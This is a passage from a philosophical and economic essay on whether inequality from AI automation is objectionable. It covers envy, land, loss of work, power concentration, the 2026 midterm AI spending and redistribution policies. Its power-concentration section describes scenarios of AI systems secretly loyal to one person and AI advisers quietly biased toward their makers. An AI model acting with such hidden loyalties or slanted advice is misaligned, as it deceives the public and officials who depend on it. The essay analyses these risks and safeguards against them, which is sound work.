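The intrinsic objection looks strongest here, because the gap has grown from nothing to almost 9,900 units, but levelling down also looks worst. If a fire destroyed nearly all of Ada's fortune, the hundred people would be equal again and nobody would be better off. Anyone who thinks inequality is bad in itself must accept that losing 99% of the world's wealth would be good in one respect.

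However, Temkin objects to some people's lives going worse than others', and a gap in wealth need not be a gap in well-being. If every desire really has been met, Ada's extra 9,899 units don't make her life go better than anyone else's, so Temkin has nothing to object to, however large the ratio. If the fortune does improve her life, perhaps by buying her more years, then the others lack something that wealth can buy. Their desires have not all been met, and sharing would help them. So Thompson's question loses much of its force if his condition is only roughly true. The main exceptions are goods that stay scarce however much machines produce, such as the best beach or the highest rank.

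Mowshowitz would accept far more inequality than this. Patel has said it would be hard to justify the heirs of Google co-founder Larry Page owning whole galaxies, even if everyone else had $10 million a year. Mowshowitz finds it "perfectly okay", as long as politics is stable and people can enjoy their $10 million in peace. He would gladly live in a universe where other people owned galaxies if he had a thousand times what he has now and didn't age.

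It makes sense for him to accept that bargain, but accepting a bargain doesn't show that its terms are fair. Someone might accept a dollar from a stranger who had found a million dollars in the street and still think the stranger should have offered more.

Mowshowitz also reports the economist Tom Holden's objection that people should care about unequal consumption, not unequal wealth. If Ada spends five units a year on herself and reinvests the rest, she lives only modestly better than her neighbours, and most of her fortune is machinery. Holden's objection answers a complaint about luxury, but not the complaint that some of the machinery could have been making things for other people.

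### Is it only envy?

Thompson recalls that when he was about ten, in a small town in Wisconsin, his first flight felt like a mark of status because many of his friends had never flown. Now anyone who opens Instagram sees beautiful people on private jets. He concludes that technology has made people richer but has also given them many more people to envy.

If that were the whole objection, it would be instrumental, and hiding the rich would answer it. Thompson himself says in a footnote that settling other galaxies would help because the rich would be out of sight. In the Astral Codex Ten post *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Scott Alexander imagines the rich moving to a gated world of their own, so that by the year 10,000 the average person would never have met anyone with a different level of wealth.

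This is Parfit's Divided World set in space. Someone who objects to inequality only because it causes envy would accept it, and perhaps so would someone who objects to the power of the rich over their neighbours. Temkin would still object, and his objection can't be about envy, since nobody in that world can envy the other half.

The evidence that comparison makes people unhappy is also weaker than Thompson assumes. The University of Lausanne's *Meta analysis challenges link between economic inequality and mental health* reports that Nicolas Sommet and colleagues combined 168 studies of more than 11 million people and found that the average effect of economic inequality on well-being and mental health was equivalent to zero. Inequality was associated with worse mental health only in low-income samples, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Meta-analytical effect of economic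 inequality on well-being or mental health*.

Mowshowitz cites this result against people who worry about inequality, but it counts equally against Thompson. If seeing richer people made everyone miserable, people in unequal places should be unhappier, and on average they aren't. The result is not decisive, because Sommet and colleagues rated 80% of the studies at high risk of bias. People may also compare themselves with strangers on Instagram, whom they can see from any country. And incomes have never been nearly as unequal in any country as wealth is in the example, so we can learn little from the studies about such a world.

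Philosophers have long objected to great fortunes because of what they do to the character of the rich. Williams, in *Is It All Just Envy?*, points out that Plato thought great wealth made it nearly impossible to become a good person, and that Hobbes feared the very rich would come to think themselves above the law. These objections don't depend on anyone being poor, so abundance alone would not answer them. Whether sharing the wealth would answer them depends on what corrupts the rich. If simply having a great deal corrupts people, giving everyone 100 units might corrupt everyone. If people are corrupted by having so much more than others that the usual rules seem not to apply to them, only Ada is at risk.

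### When nobody has to work for it

The difference principle justified the rich households' incomes in the earlier table only as incentives. Trammell and Patel point out that under full automation there is no need to let people keep a large share of their earnings to encourage hard work and enterprise. Machines would do the work and start the companies. Income would be almost completely unrelated to merit, so Ada could not defend her 9,900 units as a reward for effort or an incentive to work.

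A defender of large fortunes could still argue that they are savings that support growth. Today, growth in rich countries comes mainly from technology that saves labour, so a tax that reduces saving does limited damage to long-run growth. Under full automation, machines would build more machines, and the economy would grow about as fast as owners reinvested. Trammell and Patel conclude that taxing capital would then reduce growth much more than it does now, though they still favour it as essentially the only way to limit inequality.

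Suppose Ada's machines return 20% a year and she reinvests three-quarters of what she keeps after tax. The government divides the tax among the other ninety-nine people, who spend it all.

| Tax on Ada's returns | Each of the others receives in the first year | Ten years later | Thirty years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 2 | 7 | 89 |
| 50% | 10 | 21 | 88 |
| 90% | 18 | 21 | 28 |

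The others receive the most under the 90% tax for the first ten years, under the 50% tax for the next twenty, and under the 10% tax after that. Someone who applied the difference principle and cared a great deal about the distant future would therefore let Ada keep most of her returns. But the argument never justifies leaving her returns untaxed, because the others gain from her saving only if some of the growth reaches them.

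This defence also justifies the saving but not Ada's ownership. If the ninety-nine owned the machines and reinvested three-quarters of the returns, the economy would grow just as fast as it does when Ada owns them and pays no tax.

Abundance weakens the defence as well. If 20 units a year fully satisfied everyone's wants, nobody would have a reason to wait thirty years for 89. Thompson can't easily say both that people will have all they want and that taxing the rich would slow growth too much. He does mention an acute need for investment, but he means now, before AI has fully satisfied anyone's wants.

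Automation also weakens one argument on the other side. Scanlon's comparison of citizens to business partners assumes that they produce things together. If machines do nearly everything, Ada and the other ninety-nine are not partners in production. Althorpe and Finneron-Burns argue in *Productive Justice in the 'Post-Work Future'* that it would then be hard to keep seeing society as a system in which everyone contributes through work. The wealth would be more like Parfit's manna from the sky. Nobody would have a special claim to it, but that doesn't by itself show that the shares should be equal.

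Scanlon's other argument still applies, because it doesn't depend on who did the work. Ada's property rights keep ninety-nine people away from machines that could make them a hundred times richer, and they need a good reason to accept this. She could no longer justify it by saying that she worked for what she owns, but the prospect of everyone being richer in thirty years might be a good reason if she shared the growth and the others still wanted more wealth.

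### A rich person who needs nobody

Lovett thinks wealth is power because the rich can get what they want by paying other people to do it. One unit of wealth is 0.01% of Ada's fortune and 99% of what anyone else owns, so she could change almost anyone's life by paying them an amount she would hardly miss. But she may have no reason to make such an offer. She won't hire a human bodyguard, for example, if a robot would do the job better.

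But Lovett counts power as an ability, and nothing in *Wealth, Power, and Equality* implies that people have less of it when they don't want to use it. On his account, Ada's power would survive full automation as long as the others wanted what she could give them. It would also become more one-sided. An employer today needs workers, who can quit or strike, but the ninety-nine could not withhold anything Ada needed.

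If they really wanted nothing more, though, she couldn't pay them to do anything or make their lives better. So even on Lovett's account, her fortune would give her no power over them, as long as they owned whatever met their needs. If they depended on her for it, she would have power over them, like Lovett's doctor with the only cure.

People who expect a generous future sometimes overlook this difference. In Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, Alexander teases well-off people in Silicon Valley who fear joining a permanent underclass. He says their worst case is owning a terraformed moon, because Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth.

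If Ada gave away a tenth of her fortune, each of the others would have about 11 units instead of 1.01. On the logarithmic measure, the outcome would then be as good as everyone having 11.8 units. This answers much of the complaint about need but not the one about dependence, since people would get their moons only if one man kept his promise. Mowshowitz similarly says that once people without capital have no leverage, whatever they receive is charity, even if it comes through the government.

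If Thompson is right that people will keep wanting human company and human art, Ada would have a reason to hire people after all. They would have a reason to accept if she owned something they wanted that the machines couldn't make.

### What machines can't make more of

Land is the obvious example. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, models an economy in which automation makes most goods cheap while the supply of one good, such as land, stays fixed. People spend a fixed fraction δ of their money on the fixed good, after buying the automated ones. Each person's share of it is then

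share of land used = (1 − δ) × share of spending power + δ × share of land owned

Suppose there are 100 plots, δ is one half, and people can spend all their units. If everyone owns one plot, Ada uses half of 99% plus half of 1%, which is 50 plots. The table shows what happens to each of the others.

| Who owns the land | Plots used before AI | Plots used after AI | Other goods used before AI | Other goods used after AI |
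|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, one plot each | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 50 |
| Ada owns all of it | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.505 |

If the others own their land, they rent half of it to Ada and can buy fifty times as much of everything else. If they are her tenants, they lose 99% of the land they lived on, although each of them has slightly more units than before. So people can live worse even when nobody's wealth has fallen. This should matter to someone who holds the sufficiency view, because whether one unit is enough depends on how much Ada is willing to pay for the land.

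Song also shows that automation need not raise rents. In the model,

total rent = (β ÷ γ) × (M − spending on automated goods)

where M is the total amount people have besides land, and β ÷ γ is how strongly they want land compared with other goods. Rent rises only if people spend less in total on what the machines make. As with human services, that depends on how much more people buy when prices fall. If they buy so much more that their total spending goes up, rents fall. This is a theoretical result without data behind it, but it is a good reason to distrust confident claims that abundance will make land unaffordable.

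Trammell and Patel expect the pressure to be very uneven. They think the future rich might bid up the price of the world's most beautiful beach but would have no use for the million or so ordinary houses around Kansas City. They note that a buyer can get over 400 acres of pasture in Montana for the price of the median American house. On this view, most people would still have access to plenty of land, though not to the most beautiful beach, at least until solar panels and robot factories began to fill the pasture. Alexander also thinks that land on Earth and antique objects might remain prestige goods, but he doesn't find that a very harmful kind of inequality.

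He is probably right about antiques, but other scarce things matter more. Half a plot is the same size whatever the neighbours have, but status depends on rank. However productive machines become, only ten people in a hundred can be among the top ten. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that as machine-made goods become cheap, spending will move towards status, scarcity and proof that a human made something. If so, unequal wealth would matter a great deal in the markets where abundance can't help. Thompson says that nobody will impress a lover with mass-produced robot goods, but Ada could buy up the handmade ones.

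Human attention is also scarce, but everyone owns about the same amount of it, as in the first row of the table. If Ada wanted human company badly enough, the others could become much richer by selling her some of their time, as Thompson hopes. If she spent 1% of her fortune this way, she would nearly double what each of them has. If she mostly wanted more machines, as Patel suspects of the very rich, they would get almost nothing.

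Political influence is positional too, as Rawls pointed out, so objections to unequal influence don't weaken as people get richer.

### Losing the job and keeping the income

*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) notes that jobs have supplied social status, identity, routine and a way of taking part in society, as well as wages. If machines took the jobs, a government could replace the wages, but *What is Work For?* (2026) argues that money can't replace some of work's other rewards. Workers can be fully compensated for lost wages and still feel that they have lost social standing.

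Althorpe and Finneron-Burns think people would lose less than this suggests. They list five benefits of work: income, developing one's abilities, community, meaning, and contributing to society. The first four are tied to work only because people spend so much of their lives working. Someone with a secure income could become an excellent athlete even if robots played better, and could find company among friends and meaning in politics, art or religion.

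Contribution is different, because they define work as activity that meets other people's needs. Building a house as a hobby contributes nothing if robots would have built it anyway. But they think contribution matters to people's self-respect only because everyone now depends on everyone else's work. They see no reason for people to keep judging themselves by their contribution if that dependence ended.

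They may be right about a world that automation has already transformed, but they don't claim that people's feelings would change as fast as automation does. Their argument is also about whether losing work would be bad for everyone, not whether it would put some people above others. In the hundred-person example, Ada doesn't work either, so if standing came only from contributing, she would have no more of it than the rest, and nobody would have a relational objection to the loss of work.

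The objection is more serious during the transition, while some people still have jobs and others don't. Payments to the unemployed would make up for their lost income, but could also mark them as people the economy no longer needs. The problem would last longer if wealth replaced work as the main source of status. An essay from the blog No Set Gauge, which Alexander quotes, describes an imaginary Norway that is richer, more unequal and completely static. Everyone there lives well, but people are important only because of something they or their relatives did before AI took over, such as an uncle's job at OpenAI.

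Alexander doubts that people's economic positions would be frozen. If returns were a thousandfold in the first year, someone who invested half of a $50,000 basic income would have $25 million a year later, while a friend who spent it all would have only the next cheque. But the investor would not catch up with the richest, whose fortunes would also have grown a thousandfold. Scanlon's demand for a fair competition for good positions would be easy to meet, since few such positions would remain. Someone who also cared about the chance to rise would still have a complaint.

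Althorpe and Finneron-Burns expect some care work to remain. Robots may be able to feed and wash people, but they doubt that machines can give the sympathy and attention that children and old people need. Women have done most of this work, much of it unpaid. Unless people shared it more fairly, abundance would free some of them from work and leave others to provide this care.

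## Would concentrated AI wealth become concentrated power?

AI can't create more political power to share, no matter how rich it makes people. In the hundred-person example, Ada could let her ninety-nine neighbours live in comfort and still make every decision that affects them all. Whether they could stop her depends partly on why governments listen to ordinary people now.

### Why governments need the people they govern

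The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson explain democracy as a bargain between rich and poor. When the poor threaten to revolt, the rich can promise to share more, but they could break that promise once the threat has passed. Giving the poor the vote makes the promise believable, because voters can still set taxes later. In Trammell and Patel's summary, industry made this bargain possible by spreading economic power to a large number of workers who could easily organise.

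Governments also need ordinary people's taxes. Suppose the imaginary country taxes all income at 30%. Each of the 990,000 ordinary households pays $15,000 and each of the 10,000 rich ones pays $1.5 million, so ordinary households supply almost half of the revenue. A government that let their schools and hospitals decay would soon damage its own budget. If machines took over all the work and total output stayed the same, the tax would raise as much as before, but the rich households would pay all of it. The government could then neglect everyone else without losing revenue.

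Rulers also need people to carry out their orders, and people can refuse. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million, according to *Extreme power concentration*, by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Whoever leads such a large project has to convince its workers that it is at least tolerable, but a leader whose workforce consisted of AI systems would not have to. Trammell and Patel concede that a state with robot soldiers could put down a revolt without popular support.

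Ben Garfinkel is credited with arguing in 2021 that if ordinary people gained power because the economy needed them, they may lose it when the economy no longer does. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a similar argument in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), which compares AI to oil. Governments that rely on oil revenue have less reason to educate their people or keep them content, and many of them are autocracies. Norway is an exception, but it was a democracy before it found oil. Its example suggests that good institutions can survive a windfall, but it is weaker evidence that they could survive full automation, because Norway's government has needed Norwegian workers, taxpayers and soldiers all along.

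Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they need people to run. If companies and ministries replace people one job at a time because machines are cheaper or better, people could lose their influence without anyone intending it. Changes in one area would also speed up changes in others. For example, companies that no longer need workers could use their profits to lobby for laws that suit them.

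### How a few people could end up in charge

In the 80,000 Hours article, Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought defines extreme power concentration as a small number of people making all the important decisions about the future. She describes three processes that could lead to this and expects them to reinforce one another.

In a power grab, a person or small group uses AI to seize control of an existing institution, such as a government. Coups are very rare in mature democracies, partly because they need the help of many people who may refuse. Hadshar worries that officials or companies could build AI systems that obey one person instead of the law, perhaps without anyone else knowing. If governments and armies came to rely on such systems, that person would need few human accomplices.

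Economic forces could have a similar effect without a coup. Governments might come to depend on a handful of AI companies for most of their revenue, as in the tax example. A company or country might also outgrow everyone else. Suppose one company produces 1% of the world's income and doubles in size every year, while the rest of the world grows by 3%. After about seven years it would be as large as everyone else combined, and after about fourteen it would have 99% of the total. The company would have to keep its lead throughout, and Hadshar calls such scenarios quite speculative. If its rivals caught up after two years, it would still have less than 4% of the total.

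The third process is interference with what people can know, which matters because people can only resist a concentration of power that they notice. Hadshar imagines a company, Apex AI, whose systems supply the advice and economic models used by a council that runs American AI development. When the president wants to block Apex's merger with a rival, the models predict economic collapse and the proposal is dropped. Citizens who ask their own AI advisers hear that the merger serves the national interest, but those advisers run on models made by Apex or the rival.

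This is the least studied of the three processes, and Hadshar admits that some of her worries may be unfounded. Her forecast depends on AI eventually doing most or all human work, and she says she would not be very concerned about extreme concentration if AI stayed at its present level.

### A comfortable public with no say

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar imagines a future United States that still holds elections. Nobody has a job, so everyone lives on what the state provides. Small groups within the parties choose the candidates, using AI systems that favour the companies that run them. The candidate who offers the most generous benefits wins, and voters are happy because they keep getting richer. Meanwhile, a few oligarchs decide on foreign policy and investment and shape what people believe.

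Suppose every citizen in this country, oligarchs included, had an income of exactly $1 million a year. The Gini coefficient for income would be zero, but the oligarchs would still make the decisions. An equal, generous income for everyone can therefore satisfy the sufficiency view and the complaint about need while leaving power as concentrated as before.

The voters still have some power, because they can choose between two levels of benefits. They are like the middle-income Americans Gilens and Enns disagreed about, who often got the policies they wanted because richer people wanted them too. Hadshar's voters get comfort because the oligarchs don't mind paying for it. If the oligarchs did mind, there might be no candidate offering it.

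### Can democracy outlive the need for workers?

Trammell and Patel think concentrated AI wealth can become concentrated power. While democracy lasts, they expect redistribution to become easier, partly because people regard income from capital, especially inherited capital, as less deserved than wages. They think it is hopeless to try to preserve democracy by steering technology so that the economy always needs workers. Instead, they argue that societies that no longer need workers would have to maintain popular power deliberately, much as people who used to get fit through work now go to the gym.

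Trammell and Patel also say that people can have real power because they are able to destroy, not only because they are needed to produce. AI may put more destructive abilities within the reach of ordinary people, and someone who could do great damage could demand a share of the wealth. They hope for a system that gives everyone enough of this power to "demand a say", but not enough to devastate the world.

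Threatening mass harm is a poor substitute for the power to strike. A strike works only if many people join it, so its strength roughly reflects how many people have a grievance. A single person can threaten mass harm, which gives the most influence to whoever is most willing to kill. An epidemic also can't be undone, whereas strikers can return to work after a day. Almost everyone, rich or poor, would want the government to prevent such attacks, and a government that succeeded would remove this source of power. If it did so with robot soldiers and close surveillance, it would weaken peaceful protest as well.

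The first part of their case is better. Retired people do little paid work and rarely fight in wars, yet democratic governments seldom dare to cut their pensions, because they vote. A group can evidently keep its influence after the economy stops needing it. But workers also have reasons to support pensions, since they expect to retire and may have retired parents. Nobody has seen what happens when a government needs hardly any of its citizens.

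Power may also stay spread out because powerful people and institutions check one another's power. According to 80,000 Hours, no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income, no company earns as much as 1%, and most powerful people would lose if one small group took over. Competition might keep giving the public better AI. The leading developer's advantage might fade quickly, and anyone tempted to seize power with AI might fear that it would turn on them.

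These are good reasons to doubt that one person or company will end up ruling the world, but most of them are weaker reasons to think everyone else will keep a say. Fifty rival companies and governments could keep one another in check while nobody outside them had any influence. Hadshar mentions an outcome like this, in which a fairly broad set of organisations replaces today's authorities and elections no longer matter much. Competition to supply the public is the exception, because it puts some of the new abilities in ordinary people's hands.

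### What would be left of insulation?

AI would make the insulation strategy harder to carry out on several of the routes from money to influence that Christiano describes.

A cap on donations limits gifts of money, but AI can provide help that campaigns used to pay for. Hadshar imagines lobbying tailored to each member of Congress, with offers of AI assistance for their re-election campaigns. Suppose a company lends a candidate a system that does the work of ten employees who would each earn $5,000 a month. That help is worth $50,000 a month, 250 times a donation cap of $200. A cap could still work if the law counted such help as a donation at its market price. Public vouchers for campaigns would still work too, and they might buy more if AI made campaigning cheaper.

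Rules about advertising and newspapers would protect public opinion less well against biased AI advisers. People know when they are watching a political advertisement, and researchers can collect and compare the advertisements. An AI adviser talks to each person privately, so a slight bias across millions of conversations would be hard to find.

Investors' threats to move their money abroad would also become stronger. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of which raises its taxes. If the investor sends all new investment to the other country and returns are 5% a year, that country will have twice as much of the investor's capital as the first in about a decade. If returns are 100%, this takes less than a year. Robot factories could go almost anywhere, because they wouldn't need skilled workers nearby.

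Insulation also assumes that there is a government for money to influence. If one company supplied the AI systems that did the work of officials and soldiers, its owners might not need to persuade anyone. Most of the remedies 80,000 Hours suggests therefore concern AI systems rather than campaign money. Developers could train the systems to follow the law and let auditors test them for hidden loyalties. Governments could avoid depending on one supplier, protect whistleblowers, and give legislators access to the best systems.

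These rules belong to the insulation strategy because they would leave ownership as it is. Some of them, such as audits and legal protection for whistleblowers, extend what governments already do. But Hadshar is unsure how much of the problem they would solve, and notes that people in authority might remove them. Giving governments more control over AI companies could also make it easier for officials to seize power. Governments have the strongest reason to adopt such rules while they still need the people the rules protect.

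### AI money in the 2026 midterms

The US elections of November 2026 were the first real test of AI money in politics. Most of it went through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports a total of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

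Of the two main networks, Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws, while Public First wants stronger safeguards. Public First gets most of its money from the AI company Anthropic, which some critics say favours rules that would help its own business.

Leading the Future received $50.3 million between August and December 2025, according to its *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), an official filing. It reported another $25.2 million for the first three months of 2026 (Leading the Future, 2026). Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a tracker based on such filings, puts the total raised by the network's committees at $80.8 million. About $75 million of that came from four people: the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna Brockman.

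The filings don't cover everything, because both networks include nonprofits that don't have to name their donors. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that Leading the Future said in April that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, almost twice what its filings showed. Public First (2026) reported receiving $4.9 million in the first half of the year, while its parent nonprofit claimed to have raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic did not allow the nonprofit to spend its donations on elections, though, so the larger figure overstates what was available for campaigns. The Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reported in August that separate super PACs funded by Meta were ready to spend $65 million on state elections.

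| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Wants | Light national rules that override state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Spent on federal races | $37.6 million | At least $23.3 million |
| Largest item | $8.2 million against Alex Bores | $13.2 million for Alex Bores |
| Competitive general-election races | Lost | Its Democrats won, its Republicans mostly lost |

The figures for Public First come from Citation Needed's *Public First*. Other trackers give different totals, but all of them show that Bores's race was by far the most expensive. Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act, an AI safety law, ran in a Democratic primary for Congress. Leading the Future targeted and defeated him, although his supporters outspent his opponents. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the group did not get a candidate who opposed regulation.

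After that, the networks mostly avoided close contests. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that, a week before the election, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future's biggest bet was on Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline." By the count in *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), Leading the Future entered three competitive general-election races and lost them all. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

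The money may even have hurt the candidates who received it. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counts 136 races in which campaigns ran advertisements about holding technology companies to account. One of these advertisements attacked Laurie Buckhout, a North Carolina Republican who went on to lose, for her support from AI super PACs. Tech Oversight campaigns against the big technology companies and urges Democrats to keep using this message, so it has a reason to exaggerate the message's importance.

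The election results don't show that AI money can't win elections. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and most of the Republicans whom either network supported lost. Public First's results suggest that party mattered more than AI policy. Among the candidates Gage names, all four of its Democrats won and four of its five Republicans lost. Leading the Future's side was also outspent. By Gage's count, groups that favoured light regulation spent $27.9 million, while groups that favoured stronger rules spent $44.4 million. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks that AI did not decide most people's votes, though 56% of voters in an exit poll that Gage cites called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor.

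Donors may also spend money on safe seats for reasons other than winning them. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, explains that super PACs funded by the cryptocurrency industry spread small sums among candidates who are sure to win, to reward loyalty and improve the PACs' success rate. The largest of them won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. White thinks much of its influence in Congress comes from lawmakers' fear of it. If AI donors also want influence in Congress, the votes it casts in 2027 will matter more to them than the election results. Hashim expects lawmakers to fear the industry less now and thinks a strong AI law has become much more likely, but it would still need the president's signature.

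The election is therefore moderate evidence that money could not overcome an unpopular cause in 2026. It is hardly evidence about the dependence argument, because the voters who rejected Graham still had jobs, paid taxes and got their news from many sources, and AI might remove those conditions. Fortunes from AI also paid for much of the campaigning on both sides. In Bores's race, two networks with money from rival AI companies and their investors spent about $21 million fighting over a single seat. That supports the idea that rich rivals will restrain one another, but politics might also look like this if ordinary people could only choose between positions that some rich donor was willing to fund.

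### Is concentrated power bad in itself?

Most arguments against concentrated power are instrumental. People willing to seize power are often bad people, and power can corrupt good ones. The Khmer Rouge ruled Cambodia unchecked from 1975 to 1979 and killed a quarter of its people. Even well-meaning rulers might impose their moral mistakes on everyone. Hadshar asks readers to imagine that the Romans' or the Victorians' moral blind spots had become permanent policy.

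Someone who objects only to such effects has to weigh them against the benefits of concentrated power. 80,000 Hours lists several, including less pressure on AI companies to skimp on safety and less risk of war between great powers. Suppose concentrated power would lead to tyranny in one case out of five, and divided power would lead to an equally terrible war in one case out of ten. That person should then prefer divided power. If safeguards cut the risk of tyranny to one in twenty, they should prefer concentrated power.

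Others would still refuse, because they think it wrong for a few people to rule the rest, however well they rule. Lovett's benevolent dictator example is meant to support this relational objection. The 80,000 Hours article gives some weight to the common intuition that handing the future to a handful of people is wrong. It also notes that, on some philosophical views, justice and political empowerment are valuable in themselves.

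Making a ruler's power more secure can weaken the instrumental objection to it while strengthening the relational one. Hadshar points out that autocrats repress people partly because they fear losing power, so a ruler who could never lose it would have less reason to jail critics. But people who could never remove their ruler would also be more completely subordinate to that ruler.

As with Lovett's objection to wealth, levelling down is less of a problem here, because people who lose a ruler become free to decide for themselves. A critic who thinks people have no interest in running their own lives could still call the change pointless. The disagreement about Hadshar's contented voters is over whether people have that interest.

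In practice, we may seldom need to settle whether concentrated power is bad in itself or only because it can be abused. Nobody can guarantee that rulers will stay benevolent, and AI could make their rule unusually hard to end. Strikes would have no effect if nobody worked, a dictator's AI systems could carry on his policies after his death, and a single world government would have no foreign rivals. Even someone who cares only about abuses therefore has a strong reason to oppose power that nobody could take back. Only a reliable way to remove bad rulers would answer this worry, and a public that had one would no longer be powerless.

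## Which policies for sharing AI wealth answer which objection?

Suppose machines have taken over all the work in the imaginary country, and the 10,000 rich households that own them receive $9.95 million a year each. Parliament takes half of those profits in tax and divides the money equally among all one million households. Everyone gets $49,750, almost exactly what ordinary households used to earn, and the rich end up with about $5.02 million. The incomes are back where they were before automation, so anyone who objected to them then has the same reason to object now. But ordinary households now depend on parliament for all of their income.

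### A basic income or a share of the companies

The payment in this example is a universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. Parliament could produce the same incomes with universal basic capital, by taking half of the companies' shares and dividing them equally among all households. Each household would receive $49,750 in dividends from these shares. The rich would then own just over half of the companies, rather than all of them as they do under the tax.

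Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, survey the main proposals for an economy in which machines do every task better than people. They find that basic capital and a basic income funded by taxes on capital can both reduce income inequality permanently. Basic capital has the advantage of growing with the economy. If profits doubled, its dividend would rise to $99,500 without a vote, while a cash payment would stay at $49,750 until parliament raised it, unless the law tied it to profits. Growiec and colleagues expect the owners of capital to lobby against such a law.

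The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood argue that broad ownership of AI companies works as insurance. If AI falls short of expectations, the shares are worth little, but people still have their wages. If AI replaces workers, the shares pay most when people need the money. This works only if people receive the shares before anyone knows which will happen.

The shares would also have to be impossible to sell. If machines return 20% a year, a share that pays $49,750 a year is worth about $250,000. Some households would sell and spend the money, and their children would have neither wages nor dividends. Growiec and colleagues think sales like these would undo the policy. For the same reason, Trammell and Patel consider a legal limit on how fast people may spend their assets.

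No country has a permanent basic income. In trials, basic income has generally made people more secure and had little effect on how much they work, according to Growiec and colleagues, though a trial can't show what a permanent national payment would do. Under full automation, there would be no need to worry that people might stop working.

Either policy would satisfy someone who holds the sufficiency view and thinks $49,750 is enough. It would also free people from having to work for a bad employer, which answers part of the relational objection. But the rich would still have a hundred times as much to spend on politics as anyone else. Basic capital does more about this in the long run, because it slows the growth of the largest fortunes.

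### Taxing what people spend

A consumption tax applies to what people spend but not to what they save. Suppose one person spends 1,000 units a year and ninety-nine people spend 1 each, for a total of 1,099. The government takes half of all spending in tax, about 550, and pays it back in equal sums of 5.5 per person. The big spender now consumes about 505 and everyone else about 6. The ratio between them falls from 1,000 to 84, and the Gini coefficient for consumption falls from 0.90 to 0.45.

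The tax doesn't change who owns what. If everyone lives on a 5% return, the big spender owns 20,000 units and the others own 20 each, before and after the tax. She can still buy a newspaper or threaten to close a factory. The tax gives people who object to unequal living standards a reason to welcome it, but does little for those who object to the power that comes with wealth.

This tax is attractive because it doesn't discourage saving. At a rate of one half, a person with 100 units can buy 50 units' worth of goods now, or invest the money at 20% and buy 60 units' worth next year. Waiting gets them 20% more goods, just as it would without the tax. If the government instead took half of all investment returns, waiting would get them only 10% more.

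In a note added to their essay in January 2026, Trammell and Patel accept this argument for an economy that grows in step with its capital. But they expect that a flat tax on spending with equal payments would only slow the concentration of ownership, and that a few people would still end up owning everything, because large investors earn better returns than small ones. They conclude that people who dislike unequal wealth for political reasons can't rely on this policy alone. They would need a tax code that takes a larger share of larger fortunes over time, which a flat tax does not do.

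How much the tax redistributes also depends on how much the rich spend. If the rich person in the example spent 5 units a year and reinvested the other 995, total spending would be 104. Each person would get back 0.52, and each of the other ninety-nine would consume 1.02 instead of 1.

Growiec and colleagues report that Korinek and Lockwood favour funding redistribution mainly through consumption taxes while wages are losing importance. If AI systems later used much of the economy's output for purposes other than human consumption, the government would have to tax capital directly.

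### Taxing what people own

Trammell and Patel prefer a steep, progressive tax on capital, which takes a higher percentage from larger fortunes. If a fortune earns 20% a year, an annual tax of 20% of its value stops it from growing even if its owner spends nothing, and a higher rate shrinks it. This makes the tax a much better answer than a basic income to objections about political capture and control. Growiec and colleagues rate it lower because their model treats a capital tax as changing people's incomes but not who owns what. That assumption is reasonable for a low tax, but not for one that takes more than a fortune earns.

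Taxing returns and paying them out slows growth. If owners earn and reinvest at the same rates as Ada, an untaxed economy grows by 15% a year. An economy whose government takes half of the returns and gives them to people who spend the money grows by 7.5%. If the two start out equal, the untaxed economy is nearly four times as large after 20 years, even if no investor moves abroad.

But investors would quickly move their capital elsewhere. If AI chips lose 30% of their value each year, an investor who stopped buying them in one country would have only about 17% of the original value left there after five years. Trammell and Patel add that future factories might operate in international waters or in space, where no government could tax them.

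Governments can punish tax havens today with little harm to their own economies. In 2010 the United States threatened to withhold 30% of payments to foreign banks that hid American customers, and Switzerland gave up its banking secrecy. Such threats work because a haven with few people has a small economy. Once capital no longer needs workers, a haven's economy could outgrow those of the countries that threatened it. Trammell and Patel therefore think that a tax on capital would need almost worldwide agreement, and they have only a faint hope that AI will make agreements easier to monitor and enforce.

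This forecast assumes that capital can move freely and that only saving limits growth. A country might still keep investors by offering safety, reliable courts or scarce minerals. It could also tax companies on what they sell there, wherever their factories are, as one version of basic capital would do. Such a tax works as long as the country's people have money to spend. A consumption tax has a similar advantage, because people pay it where they live, and they care more about where they live than about where their machines are.

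A tax on land doesn't reduce the supply of land or drive it abroad. But land and other natural resources earn only about 5% of income, so a tax on them can't raise more than that. In the imaginary country, it would raise less than $5,000 a year per household.

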